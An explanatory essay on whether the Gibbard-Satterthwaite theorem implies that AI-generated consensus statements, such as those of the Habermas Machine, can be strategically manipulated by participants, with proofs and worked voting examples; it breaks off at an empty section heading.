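# Does the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem make AI-written consensus statements manipulable?

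## Voting rules, strategic voting and AI-written consensus statements

The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem is a result in social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions. It concerns strategic voting, which means misstating one's preferences on a ballot to get a better result. The theorem applies to any voting rule that involves no chance, has three or more possible outcomes and accepts any preferences voters might have. Every such rule either lets one voter always determine the outcome or gives some voter, in some situation, a reason to vote strategically.

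An AI-written consensus statement is a short text that a large language model composes from what people have written about a question, and that its makers present as those people's common ground. Because nobody in the process ranks candidates or marks a ballot, it is not obvious that a theorem about voting is relevant.

### Preferences, ballots and rules

Suppose a group must choose one of several outcomes. Each member has a preference ordering, which ranks the outcomes from best to worst. A voting rule takes a ballot from each voter, here also a ranking, and returns one outcome. The rule is deterministic if the same ballots always produce the same outcome. Its range is the set of outcomes that some combination of ballots can produce, which may not include every outcome the voters rank. The preference domain is the set of orderings that the analyst assumes voters might hold. An unrestricted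 domain contains every possible ordering.

Much of the study of strategic voting depends on distinguishing a voter's ballot from their preference ordering, though the two look alike on paper. In *Strategic Manipulation in Voting*, Endriss (2024) calls a voter truthful when the two match. Because only the ballot is counted, a voter may get a better result by voting untruthfully. A dominant strategy is an action that serves a voter at least as well as any other, whatever the other voters do. A rule is strategyproof if reporting one's true preferences is always a dominant strategy.

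If a rule is not strategyproof, there is at least one situation in which a voter can manipulate it, meaning they get an outcome they prefer by submitting what someone with other preferences would sincerely submit. "Manipulation" doesn't imply wrongdoing here. Conitzer and Walsh, in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, use it as a technical term and grant that one may not find strategic voting manipulative in the ordinary sense. A rule is dictatorial if one fixed voter can secure any outcome in the range. Dictatorial rules are strategyproof because the dictator has no reason to lie and nobody else's ballot matters.

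### Seven voters and three rules

Seven people choose between A, B and C. Their true preferences are these:

| Number of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A | B | C |
| 3 | B | A | C |
| 1 | C | B | A |

They use plurality, so the outcome with the most first places wins. Ties go to the earlier letter of the alphabet. If everyone votes truthfully, A and B have three first places each, C has one, and A wins on the tie-break. The last voter likes A least. If she falsely puts B first instead of C, B has four first places and wins, which she prefers to A winning.

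Plurality ignores everything below first place, but rules that use the whole ranking can also be manipulated. The Borda count gives two points for a first place, one for a second and none for a third. With truthful ballots, B now wins with ten points to A's nine, and the last voter has no cause for complaint. But if one of the A supporters ranks C second and B third, B drops to nine points, ties with A, and loses on the tie-break. *In Praise of Manipulation* (Dowding and van Hees, 2006) reports that the French mathematician Borda knew of this weakness and answered, "My scheme is only intended for honest men".

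A runoff does better with these seven voters. The two outcomes with the most first places go into a second count, where the majority decides. A and B go through, the last voter's ballot goes to B, and B wins by four to three. No single voter can get a result she prefers by changing her ballot. However, the runoff can be manipulated if the group is slightly different, with two people ranking B, A, C and two ranking C, B, A. With truthful ballots, A has three first places, and B and C have two each. B gets the second place in the runoff on the tie-break and beats A by four to three. An A supporter can prevent this by putting C, her last choice, at the top of her ballot. C then leads with three first places, A takes the other runoff place on the tie-break, and A beats C by four to three.

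Replacing a voting rule to fix its weakness introduced a different weakness each time, although the last one was harder to find. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem proves that such a weakness always exists.

### The theorem

Under the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, a deterministic voting rule is either dictatorial or manipulable if its range contains at least three outcomes and voters may hold any possible ordering of the outcomes. Gibbard (1977) uses similar wording for the precise form of the result in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, and adds that it holds whether or not voters may express indifference between outcomes.

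Salles recalls in *Michael Dummett on Social Choice and Voting* that the philosopher Michael Dummett and the voting theorist Robin Farquharson stated the conjecture in passing in 1961. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved it in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (1973), deriving it from a more general theorem about game forms, which are rules that turn people's actions, of any kind, into an outcome. The economist Mark Satterthwaite reached the result independently in his 1973 doctoral thesis and published it in 1975, according to Eichinger's *Mark Allen Satterthwaite* (2009).

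The theorem needs all its conditions. With only two outcomes in the range, majority voting is strategyproof, since voting for the outcome one likes less can only help that outcome. The conclusion can also fail if some orderings never occur among the voters. The condition on the range is easy to misread because textbooks state it differently. Conitzer and Walsh count a rule as escaping the theorem if even one listed alternative can never win. Gibbard's stricter version counts only the outcomes that can occur, so a rule with a hundred names on the ballot, of which three can win, is still dictatorial or manipulable. Gibbard's version is the right one for a system that could in principle return any paragraph of English but in practice never returns most of them.

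Why should the result be true? A small case gives the flavour. Ann ranks A, C, B and Ben ranks B, C, A. C looks like the natural compromise, so suppose a strategyproof rule returns C. Suppose also that the rule never returns an outcome when both ballots place some other outcome above it. (Demuynck (2025), in *Gibbard Satterthwaite theorem*, derives this second property from strategyproofness and unanimity, the requirement that an outcome which everybody ranks first must win.)

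If Ann changes her ballot to A, B, C, both ballots place B above C, so the rule cannot return C. It cannot return A either, because then Ann would have gained by misreporting, so it must return B. By the same reasoning, if Ben alone changes his ballot to B, A, C, the rule must return A.

Both of them could also change their ballots. If Ann changes first, B is winning when Ben changes his ballot, and he still ranks B first. If his change made B lose, a voter whose true ordering was B, A, C would do better to report B, C, A, and the rule would not be strategyproof. So B must still win. If Ben changes first, A is winning when Ann changes her ballot, and the same argument shows that A must still win. A and B cannot both win on the same ballots, so a strategyproof rule cannot return C for the original ones.

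Demuynck applies this argument to any number of outcomes and concludes that, with two voters, the winner is always somebody's first choice. He then shows that it is always the same person's first choice, and extends the proof to larger groups by induction. This matters for procedures meant to find common ground, because the first outcome the argument rules out is the one that both voters could live with but neither liked best.

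### What the theorem leaves open

Under Gibbard's definition, a voting rule is manipulable if a voter could gain from a false ballot in even one conceivable situation. The theorem establishes that such a situation exists, but not how often it comes up. Friedgut, Keller and colleagues have a result on frequency for elections among three alternatives. If the rule is far from being a dictatorship and far from having only two possible winners, a random false ballot by a single random voter succeeds with a probability that is not negligible. This makes it harder to dismiss the theorem as being only about freak cases, though the result assumes a random electorate, which real electorates are not.

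The theorem also doesn't show that manipulation is easy. As Vlek (2009) notes in *Allan Gibbard*, a manipulable rule fails to guarantee that people can't manipulate it, but it does not put them in a position to do so. The last of the seven voters needed to know that A and B were tied without her vote. In general, according to Dowding and van Hees, a successful manipulator has to know her own preferences, everyone else's preferences and how the rule works, which they consider stringent demands in the real world. The theorem is also about one person acting alone. Endriss illustrates strategic voting with a stylised version of Florida in the 2000 US presidential election, in which Ralph Nader's supporters had a reason to vote for Al Gore to stop George W. Bush. One person can change the result in a group of seven, but Dowding and van Hees point out that almost certainly no single Nader supporter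 could have changed the Florida result by switching.

Whether manipulation is harmful is a separate dispute. Conitzer and Walsh give several reasons to think it is. An outcome that nearly everyone likes can lose because nearly everyone expects it to lose, and afterwards nobody learns how popular it was. Badly informed voters cast less effective ballots than well-informed ones. Working out how to vote also takes effort that people could have put into something else.

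Dowding and van Hees take the other side, and distinguish sincere from insincere manipulation. Under plurality, the last of the seven voters manipulates sincerely. She votes for B because she wants B to win and knows that C has no chance, which they regard as no more dishonest than buying beer when one cannot afford champagne. The A supporter who puts C first in the runoff manipulates insincerely, since she does not want C at all. They show that plurality permits only sincere manipulation. They also argue that the chance to vote strategically gives people a reason to learn about one another and about the procedure, and that democrats should welcome this.

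This is a reasonable defence of elections, but it seems weaker for consensus statements. Dowding and van Hees report an argument by the political scientist William Riker that, since any result may be the product of manipulation, no result can count as the will of the people. Even if Riker is right, an election is still useful because it fills an office. A consensus statement has little use if it does not report what the participants think.

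### From ballots to written opinions

Here, an aggregator is a system that takes one text, called a submission, from each participant and returns a collective statement. In a typical design, a language model drafts several candidate statements from the submissions. A model called a preference predictor then estimates from each submission how its author would rank the candidates, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to pick the winner. The Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers presented in 2024, is the best-known aggregator of this type. Simpler aggregators put all the submissions into a single prompt and ask the model for a statement that everyone could accept.

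The definition of manipulation applies to AI-written consensus statements with little change. In a town discussing a charge for driving into its centre, a resident who is mildly against the charge, and would accept it with exemptions, could write as if she would never accept it, hoping that the statement will then leave the charge out. If this works, she has gained by misstating her preferences, as the A supporter did under the Borda count.

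It is less clear whether there must always be a resident who can do this. There appears to be no published proof that applies the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem to aggregators as a class, and a defender could cite three of their features as reasons to think it does not apply.

The most visible difference is that participants submit free text, while the theorem as stated above is about ranked ballots. A text can give reasons, state conditions and express doubt. Two people with identical preferences will hardly ever write the same one, so there is no single "truthful ballot" to compare a false one with.

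An election starts with a list of candidates, whereas an aggregator generates its statements after participants have made their submissions, and partly from those submissions. Participants therefore cannot rank the statements beforehand, and a new submission may produce a new statement. The theorem requires only that the range contain at least three outcomes, but establishing the range of such a system takes some argument.

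The last feature, which has the strongest mathematical support, is that preferences over statements have a structure that comes from what the statements mean. The theorem assumes that voters might hold any ordering of the alternatives. Moreno and Walker observe that in its original form it therefore left open whether a better rule might exist where the alternatives have some natural structure, such as an order along a line. For example, a resident whose favourite statement supports the charge with an exemption for nurses will probably rank a version that exempts nurses and carers above one that rejects the charge altogether. If all participants can be relied on to rank statements this way, there are orderings that none of them holds, and the proof can no longer assume that somebody might.

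## Why free text does not avoid the theorem

Free text does not avoid the theorem, because Gibbard derived his result about voting from a theorem about game forms, in which a participant's action can be a ranking, a bid, a gesture or an essay. A voting rule is the special case in which each participant reports a preference ordering.

A game form is straightforward if every participant has a dominant strategy, whatever her preference ordering. The theorem is that every straightforward game form with at least three possible outcomes is dictatorial.

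### How the proof works

The proof relies on an impossibility theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. It concerns rules that turn individual rankings into a collective ranking of all the outcomes, not just a winner. Suppose there are at least three outcomes and the rule accepts every combination of individual rankings. Suppose also that it ranks A above B whenever everybody does, and that its ordering of A and B depends only on how individuals rank those two. Arrow proved that the rule must then have a dictator, whose strict preferences always become the collective ones.

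Vlek outlines how Gibbard gets from a straightforward game form to a collective ranking of this kind, and the following argument fills the gaps. We can pick one dominant strategy for each participant and each ranking she might hold, then define a voting rule that collects rankings, plays the strategy picked for each participant's reported ranking, and announces the outcome. This rule is strategyproof because a participant who reported a false ranking would only make it play a strategy that serves her no better than the one for her true ranking.

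To find out whether A ranks above B collectively, the clerk edits each participant's ranking. He moves A and B to the top, keeping the participant's order between them, and lists everything else below in the same fixed order for everyone. If a participant submitted D, B, C, A, and the fixed order is alphabetical, her edited ranking is B, A, C, D. The clerk then applies his voting rule to the edited rankings, and whichever of A and B wins ranks higher collectively.

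No third outcome can win this contest. The participants can start from any combination of actions that produces A and switch, one at a time, to the dominant strategies for their edited rankings. After each switch, the outcome is at least as good as before by the edited ranking of the person who switched. Only A and B are at the top of that ranking, so the outcome is still A or B.

Arrow's conditions now follow. If everybody prefers A to B, every edited ranking has A alone in first place, so the outcome stays A by the same argument. The condition on pairs holds because the edited rankings differ only in whether they put A above B.

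The collective comparisons must also form a ranking, without a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Suppose all three are lifted to the top of everyone's ranking and A wins. The participants then drop C, one at a time, to its place in the fixed order. Under a strategyproof rule, none of these changes can make a new outcome win, because someone could then gain by misreporting. If the participant making the change ranked the new winner above A beforehand, she would gain by making it. If she ranked it below A, she still does, because dropping C lifts nothing above A, so someone whose true ranking was the new one would gain by reporting the old one. A therefore keeps winning, which means it beats B, and by the same reasoning it beats C. Since every three outcomes include one that beats the other two, there are no cycles.

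Arrow's theorem supplies a dictator for this collective ranking. She also controls the game form, even when the other participants play strategies that are not dominant for any ordering. Suppose she plays her dominant strategy for an ordering with A at the top, but the outcome is B. Let the others switch to their dominant strategies for the ordering that puts B first, A second and the rest in the fixed order. The outcome remains B, because everyone who switches now likes B best. Then let her switch to her dominant strategy for the ordering A, B and the rest. If the outcome became A, her original strategy would not have been dominant. If it became anything other than A or B, her new strategy would not be dominant. So the outcome is still B. But everyone is now playing a dominant strategy for the edited rankings used to compare A with B, and since the dictator prefers A, the outcome should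 be A. This contradiction shows that her original strategy secures A whatever the others do, and the same argument applies to every other outcome.

### An aggregator as a game form

A language model builds a statement token by token, a token being a word or part of a word, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Under deterministic decoding, the software always takes the most probable one. The same model, with the same instructions and the same submissions, then returns the same statement. (If the software draws tokens at random, the outcome is a lottery and needs a different theorem.) With deterministic decoding, an aggregator is a function

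statement = g(text₁, text₂, …, textₙ)

and that is a game form. It does not matter that the function runs through billions of model parameters which nobody can interpret. The proof never looks inside g.

What participants submit also makes no difference. Endriss points out in *Vote Manipulation in the Presence of Multiple Sincere Ballots* that the voting theorem is about full rankings, so strictly speaking it needs a separate check even for plurality, where a ballot names one candidate. The game-form theorem makes such checks unnecessary. It covers an aggregator that asks residents to rate proposals from one to seven, or to write an essay and attach a score, just as it covers one that uses ranked ballots.

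Three trial runs are enough to check whether there are at least three possible statements. Suppose everyone in the town writes in favour of the charge for driving into the centre, then everyone writes in favour of it with exemptions for care workers, and then everyone writes against it. Any adequate aggregator would return three different statements.

The theorem still applies if many of the possible statements are paraphrases between which participants are indifferent, because one can treat each group of paraphrases as a single outcome. The function from texts to groups is still a game form, and the three trial runs still lead to three different groups.

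If no participant can dictate the statement, and participants may rank the possible statements in any order, the aggregator is not straightforward. This means that at least one participant, with some preferences, has no text that is best to submit whatever the others write.

### Submissions in several rounds

Many aggregators let participants respond to a draft. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar et al., 2025) describes a procedure in which three to five people each write an opinion and a language model drafts a consensus statement. Each person then critiques the draft without seeing what the others wrote, and the model revises the statement. Because this resembles a conversation more than an election, one might hope that the chance to object later removes the need for strategy at the start.

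The theorem covers this case too, because an action in a game form can be a contingency plan. A participant's plan consists of an opinion and a critique for every draft she might receive. If there were only two possible opinions, three possible drafts and two possible critiques, she would have 2 × 2³ = 16 plans. Real texts allow far more, but if the model is deterministic, the participants' plans together still determine the drafts and the final statement. Jarrett and colleagues use a similar formal model, in which a participant's behaviour is a function from what she has seen so far to what she writes next. They note that this could equally be called a strategy.

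The Habermas Machine collects rankings as well as texts. According to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), participants rank initial statements, write critiques of the winner, rank the revised statements, and finally choose between the initial and the revised winner. A participant can plan all of these responses together. Nobody could gain in the last step by choosing the statement she likes less, but this would not make the whole procedure strategyproof even if that choice settled the outcome, because the earlier opinions, critiques and rankings determine which two statements are in the final. The runoff among seven voters had the same weakness, since the A supporter got the result she wanted by helping to choose A's opponent.

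A participant's plan can specify how she would react to every possible draft. Even so, under the theorem's conditions, at least one participant has no plan that is always best. Reacting to a draft may well help her in practice, but she still has to guess what the others will do.

### From "no best text" to "a reason to misrepresent"

A participant can lack a dominant text without having a reason to be dishonest. Similarly, a tennis player has no serve that is best against every opponent, but she misrepresents nothing by serving to the backhand. Vlek makes the general point that a game form does not specify which strategy is honest, so it cannot be manipulable on its own.

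To speak of manipulation one has to add what may be called a sincere-text map. For each participant, this map takes every preference ordering she might hold to the text that she would sincerely write if she held it. *On the Manipulability of Voting Systems* (2012) uses the same device for ballots under the name "sincerity function". If σ₁ is the first participant's map, σ₂ the second's and so on, one can compose the maps with the aggregator:

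v(P₁, …, Pₙ) = g(σ₁(P₁), …, σₙ(Pₙ))

Here P₁ is the first participant's preference ordering. Since v maps orderings to statements, it is a voting rule, even though nobody in the town writes down a ranking. If v has at least three possible outcomes, is defined for every ordering and has no dictator, the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem implies that it is manipulable. In some situation, a participant can get a statement she prefers by writing what she would sincerely have written if her preferences had been different.

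The false submission is one that she would have written in good faith if she held other opinions, in her own style and with her own spelling mistakes. A moderator who read it could not tell from the text that it was false.

Researchers have worked on building something close to this map. Jarrett and colleagues fine-tune language models to write on behalf of particular people in a consensus procedure. They judge such a "digital representative" by whether the procedure leads to equally good outcomes when the model takes the person's place, so the model doesn't have to reproduce the person's exact words.

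The condition that v has at least three outcomes needs checking separately, because composing the maps with the aggregator can reduce the number of outcomes. Suppose everyone in the town, when sincere, writes only "for" or "against", and the model returns the majority view. Then v has two outcomes and is strategyproof, even if more unusual texts could lead the model to other statements. But the game form g still has more than two outcomes, so some participant would do better in some situation by writing one of those unusual texts. For most questions this has no practical importance. The three unanimous groups in the trial runs all wrote sincerely, so v still has at least three outcomes.

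### One preference, many honest texts

The weak point in this argument is the assumption that each ordering has one sincere text. Endriss observes that the voting theorem, as usually stated, makes the same assumption about ballots, and that approval voting violates it. Under approval voting, each voter approves as many candidates as she likes, and the candidate with the most approvals wins. A ballot is sincere if the voter prefers every candidate she approves to every candidate she leaves out. A voter who ranks A above B and B above C can therefore sincerely approve A alone, or A and B.

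Which of these ballots is better depends on how the others vote. Suppose ties go to the earlier letter and the other voters have given A four approvals, B five and C two. If she approves only A, A ties with B and wins the tie-break, but if she approves both, B wins. Now suppose the others have given A one approval, B four and C five. If she approves only A, C wins, but if she approves both, B ties with C and wins the tie-break. No ballot is best in both situations, which is what the game-form theorem leads us to expect.

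Yet she never has to lie. Suppose W would win if she cast a particular ballot. She could instead approve W and everyone she likes better than W, which is a sincere ballot. W then has at least as many approvals as before, and no candidate she likes less has gained any, so either W or someone she prefers wins. This argument requires a fixed order for breaking ties. Endriss shows that if ties are left open, a voter still has no reason to cast an insincere ballot with three candidates, but may have one with four.

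Like approval voting, free text lets people choose among several sincere responses. The resident who is mildly against the charge can write that she opposes it as it stands, or that she would accept it if care workers were exempt. If she expects most people to oppose the charge, stating her opposition outright may help defeat it. If she expects most to support it, the conditional version may win the exemption. Both statements are true, so she can choose between them strategically without lying. Endriss quotes the political scientist Richard Niemi's complaint that having several sincere strategies "almost begs voters to behave strategically", and writing prose allows far more such strategies than ticking boxes.

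In approval voting, some honest ballot always does as well as any lie. This guarantee depends on approving a candidate never harming that candidate's chances. It seems unlikely to carry over to free text, because there is no obvious reason that writing in favour of something should never harm its chances with a language model. A paragraph in favour of exemptions might lead the model to treat them as contentious and leave them out. Jarrett and colleagues consider splitting what people write into a part that matters to the outcome and a part that does not, as one might separate meaning from form, but concede that such a split is seldom apparent.

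Whether a ballot counts as sincere also depends on how strict the standard is. Endriss, Pini and colleagues, in *Preference Aggregation over Restricted Ballot Languages*, propose three standards for ballots that cannot express a voter's whole ordering. For an approval voter who ranks A, B, C, D, the loosest standard forbids only ballots that contradict her ordering. It admits four of the fifteen possible ballots, including the one that approves everybody. A stricter standard excludes that ballot because she could have revealed more of her ordering. The strictest admits only the ballot that agrees with her ordering on the most pairs, which is the one approving A and B.

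They also prove that if the ballot language can express a voter's full ordering, only the ballot that expresses it meets either of the stricter standards. Free text can express any ordering at sufficient length, so under those standards a sincere resident would have to submit a complete ranking of the possible statements. A usable standard for prose must therefore be looser, counting a text as sincere if it implies nothing false about what its author wants.

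Endriss and colleagues redefine strategyproofness to require only that a voter can always do as well with some sincere ballot as with an insincere one. They note that this is easier to achieve when the standard of sincerity is looser. For consensus statements, a loose standard is a drawback. Two residents with the same preferences may push the statement in different directions because they guessed differently about their neighbours, and so one wrote bluntly and the other conditionally. Neither has lied, but the statement reflects those guesses as well as their opinions.

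### Vast and continuous sets of statements

Another argument for exempting aggregators from the theorem is that they write their statements instead of choosing from a list, and the number of statements a model could write seems unlimited.

Any actual system can produce only a finite number of statements. Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, treat generation as a path through a tree in which each branch adds a token. If the model chooses among B tokens at each step and stops after at most L steps, it can produce at most about B^L complete statements. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a limit of 200 steps, that is 10^1000 statements, a finite number well above the minimum of three possible outcomes that the theorem requires.

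Generating the statements after the submissions does not avoid the theorem either. Once the model, its instructions and the length limit are set, the function g and its range are fixed. Even a statement that surprises everyone in the town was in the range before anyone wrote a submission. The range is therefore an agenda, although no one has drawn it up or could read it. Blair and Larson warn that free-form input takes some control over the agenda away from the organisers but can give that control to the language model, whose choices remain opaque.

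A resident deciding whether to slant her submission only needs to compare the statement she expects if she writes honestly with the one she expects if she writes something else. She does not have to rank all 10 to the power 1,000 statements in her head, which no one could do. The full ranking is the analyst's summary of how she would make all such comparisons.

Suppose, though, that the outcomes really were continuous, as they would be if the aggregator could recommend any charge between zero and twenty pounds. The unrestricted domain would then include very odd preferences, such as those of a resident who likes a charge of five pounds best and ranks every other amount within a penny of it last. A critic could fairly say that an impossibility that depends on such preferences is of no practical interest.

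Barberà and Peleg (1990) answer this criticism in *Strategy-proof voting schemes with continuous preferences*. They allow only continuous preferences, meaning that if one outcome is better than another, a small enough change to either does not reverse the ranking. They prove that every non-dictatorial voting rule that can select more than two outcomes is still manipulable. When the number of alternatives is finite, their theorem is equivalent to the original, because there are no arbitrarily small changes and every ordering counts as continuous. When the number is infinite, neither theorem implies the other. So assuming that people find similar statements about equally welcome is not enough to avoid manipulability.

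Stronger assumptions about preferences can make non-dictatorial strategyproof rules possible. Moreno (1994), in *Strategy-Proof Mechanisms with Monotonic Preferences*, reviews the case where preferences are convex as well as continuous. Convexity roughly means that a mixture of two outcomes is never worse than the worse of the two. Non-dictatorial strategyproof rules then exist if the rule's range lies along a line, and they work by taking a kind of median. If the range extends in two or more dimensions, a theorem by Lin Zhou shows that only dictatorial rules are strategyproof.

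These results differ in the preferences that participants might hold and in the shape of the range. The theorem depends on the preference domain, but not on ranked ballots or discrete outcomes. Gibbard's proof shows why. To compare "introduce the full charge" with "introduce no charge", the clerk has to move both to the top of everyone's ranking, above "introduce the charge with exemptions". This makes sense only if a resident could sincerely prefer both extremes to the compromise. If no resident could, the clerk has no dominant strategy to play on her behalf, and the proof cannot continue.

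## How the Habermas Machine turns opinions into a winning statement

The Habermas Machine uses two kinds of election to produce a statement, one in which a model fills in the participants' ballots and one in which they fill in their own. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the design and the experiments that tested it on 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom. The system is named after Jürgen Habermas, a theorist who proposed that rational people would come to agree if they deliberated under ideal conditions.

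### The protocol

Participants work in groups of about five and never talk to one another. Each has five minutes to write a private answer to a question such as "should we lower the voting age to 16?". Answers must be 10 to 200 words long. They average 65 words and usually state a position with some reasons for it.

A version of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, then drafts 16 candidate statements from the answers. The researchers had trained it further on statements that earlier participants rated highly. The preference predictor, a much smaller version of Chinchilla, estimates from each participant's answer how much she would agree with each candidate. Sorting the candidates by these estimates gives her predicted ranking. A voting rule called the Schulze method combines the predicted rankings to pick a winner, and the machine discards the other candidates.

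The machine repeats this procedure to produce several winners, four according to *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026). Participants rank these statements, and the Schulze method picks the group's initial statement from the rankings. Each participant then writes a private critique of it. The generator drafts new candidates from the answers, the critiques and the initial statement, and both elections take place again. Finally, participants say whether they prefer the initial winner or the revised one. A round on one question lasts about 15 minutes.

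The researchers trained the predictor on rankings from earlier participants. They split the rankings into pairs and fitted a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each statement a score for each person. A person prefers a statement with score s to one with score t with probability eˢ / (eˢ + eᵗ). In effect, the predictor inverts the sincere-text map, going from a text to a preference ordering. It can learn this only from people who wrote and ranked sincerely, and it cannot detect whether the next participant is sincere.

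### What the experiments found

The data date from January to August 2023, and language models have improved a lot since. As a benchmark, the researchers recruited 75 groups of six people and made one member of each group the mediator, who earned a bonus each time the group liked their statement best. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time and the mediator's 44 per cent. The mediators were not professionals, and the machine wrote longer statements (126 words on average, against 105), but participants still endorsed its statements more strongly after the analysis controlled for length.

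In three further sets of groups, participants preferred the revised statement to the initial one 64 to 68 per cent of the time. They might have preferred it simply because they had put more effort into it. To test this, the researchers had another 50 groups write critiques and then rank statements from two versions of the machine, only one of which had received the critiques. The groups ranked that version's statements higher.

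The process also moved participants towards agreement. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the share of a group that agreed with a position and the share that disagreed, and this gap grew by about eight percentage points. In one set of groups, the proportion with no disagreement rose from 23 to 39 per cent. Agreement did not grow in groups whose members only read one another's opinions. A virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people, chosen to represent the UK population, gave similar results.

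It is unclear how much of this would hold if participants could gain by misreporting. Tessler and colleagues list people who "strategically adopt extreme views" among the faults of ordinary deliberation, but none of their seven evaluation experiments was about strategic submissions to the machine. The researchers instead ask that users be prepared to contribute in good faith.

### The Schulze method

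The Schulze method starts by comparing statements two at a time. One statement beats another if more people rank it higher, and the margin is the difference between the numbers of people who prefer each. A statement that beats every other one wins outright. Sometimes no statement does, because majorities can form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

The method then looks at chains of victories. If A beats B and B beats C, there is a chain from A to C, and its strength is the smallest margin in it. One statement finishes ahead of another if its strongest chain to the other is stronger than the strongest chain back. Arora, Eppstein and Huynh note in *Fast Schulze Voting Using Quickselect* that when no two margins are equal, exactly one statement has nothing ahead of it. That statement wins. Ties need a separate procedure.

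The Wikimedia Foundation and the Pirate Party of Sweden, among others, have adopted the Schulze method for internal votes. *The Schulze Method of Voting* (Schulze, 2018) shows that it meets many formal criteria. One is monotonicity, which means that ranking a statement higher can never make it lose. Another is independence of clones, which is why the Habermas Machine uses the method. The generator often drafts several nearly identical statements, which would split the vote under plurality. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem implies that the method cannot be strategyproof.

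In the town example, let A be a charge that exempts care workers, B no charge, and C a charge that everyone pays. Of five residents, the first two rank these A > B > C, the third B > A > C, the fourth C > A > B, and the fifth B > C > A. Suppose the machine misreads the third resident's ranking as B > C > A.

| Comparison | True rankings | Third resident read as B, C, A |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | A wins 3–2 | A wins 3–2 |
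| A against C | A wins 3–2 | C wins 3–2 |
| B against C | B wins 4–1 | B wins 4–1 |

With the true rankings, A beats both other statements and wins. With the altered one, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. The strongest chain from A to B is the direct victory, with a margin of 1. The strongest chain from B to A goes through C, with margins of 3 and 1, so its strength is also 1, and neither A nor B is ahead of the other. C can't win, because B beats it directly by a margin of 3 and the chain from C back to B, through A, has a strength of only 1. A and B therefore tie.

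If a coin toss settles the tie, the third resident gets B half the time instead of never, which is a gain however slightly she prefers B to A. If the system instead broke ties by a fixed order with B ahead of A, she would always get B. With A ahead of B, her misreport would gain her nothing, but the theorem guarantees that in some other group of residents, someone could gain by misreporting.

She could not have helped B against A directly, since her true ranking already puts B higher. But she can make A lose to another statement. Likewise, under any rule that always elects a statement that beats all the others when there is one, one person can replace that winner with something she likes better only by helping a third statement beat it or tie with it.

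### A false ranking in prose

When the participants themselves vote, they can misreport their preferences on an ordinary ballot. The third resident does this by putting A last when she ranks the statements on her screen. The theorem applies directly because the participants rank a fixed list, so no theory of what makes a text sincere is needed. The winning statement then goes through critique and revision, so a careful strategist would rank the statements by what she expects each to become.

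In the simulated election, she has to misreport her preferences in her written opinion, before any statement exists. She might write that she opposes the charge, but if the council insists on one, everybody should pay because exemptions are unfair. The fifth resident could have written the same opinion sincerely. The false ordering puts both extremes above the compromise, and Gibbard's proof depends on the assumption that somebody could hold an ordering of this kind.

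The predictor might not interpret her text as she intended. If hardly anyone in the training data ranked statements this way, it might still put the exemptions second. A weak predictor gives some protection against this kind of manipulation, but it does so by ignoring part of what people write, including what the fifth resident sincerely writes.

*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* reports that when researchers removed parts of the system in turn, the simulated election, which uses the predicted rankings, contributed most to producing statements that groups strongly endorsed. The paper suggests showing participants their predicted rankings and letting them correct mistakes. That would make the machine fairer to people whose rankings it predicts wrongly. It would also make manipulation easier, because a participant could enter a false ranking as a correction instead of having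 to find words that lead the machine to predict it.

They also explain why the machine uses rankings. An earlier system by some of the same researchers combined predicted scores, with some versions weighting everyone's equally and others considering only the most dissatisfied participant's. With scores, people can gain by greatly overstating how much they like or dislike a statement. In a ranking, the worst the third resident can do to A is put it last.

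### Influence over the candidate list

A submission does more than determine its author's predicted ranking. If G is the generator, R the predictor and S the Schulze method, the simulated election is

winner = S(R(t₁, C), …, R(tₙ, C)), where C = G(t₁, …, tₙ)

Here t₁ is the first participant's text and C is the list of candidates. The generator draws its drafts at random, so C varies from run to run, but the formula holds the random draws fixed. t₁ appears twice, in the first participant's own ballot and in the list that everybody's ballot is based on.

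In an election with a fixed list of candidates, C would be a constant, and a voter's ballot could change only her own ranking. In the Habermas Machine, a participant's written opinion affects both her ranking and the list of candidate statements. If the list changes, every other participant's ballot changes too, because it has to rank the new candidates.

Suppose two residents rank the options C, A, B, one ranks them A, B, C, and two rank them B, A, C. If all three are on the list, A, which exempts care workers, wins because it beats each of the others by three to two. Now suppose only one resident has thought of the exemption, and her favourite is B, no charge at all. The others would like the exemption if they saw it. If she mentions it, the generator drafts A and A wins. If she leaves it out, the list contains only B and C, and B wins by three to two.

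She could not have done as well with a fixed list. Her only useful misreport would be to rank A last, which creates a cycle with three equal margins and therefore a three-way tie. A random tie-break would then select C, her last choice, one time in three. Not mentioning exemptions carries no such risk, and nothing she submits is false.

A participant can also change the winner by adding an idea. For example, in a group of seven, two people rank the statements A, B, D, three rank them B, D, A and two rank them D, A, B. If the list contains only A and B, A wins by four to three. Now one of B's supporters includes the idea for D in her submission, and the generator drafts D. D beats A by five to two, and B beats D by five to two. The chain from B through D to A has a strength of 3, while A's direct victory over B has a margin of 1, so B wins.

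These examples assume that the generator drafts an idea if and only if somebody mentions it. A real generator may propose exemptions that nobody mentioned, or overlook them in a long submission. According to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, the 2024 system had no special mechanism for making the candidates diverse and only ensured that the generator did not propose exactly the same statement twice. So a compromise that one person suggests in passing could well be missing from all 16 drafts.

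Independence of clones does block one way of exploiting the list of drafts. A participant might write at such length about B that 11 of the 16 drafts were versions of it. If everyone ranks those versions next to one another, their number doesn't affect whether one of them wins. Chooi and colleagues object that the criterion covers only statements that every voter ranks next to one another. Two paraphrases of an opinion are usually near-copies, which can still affect the result if some people rank them apart.

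### Influence through critiques

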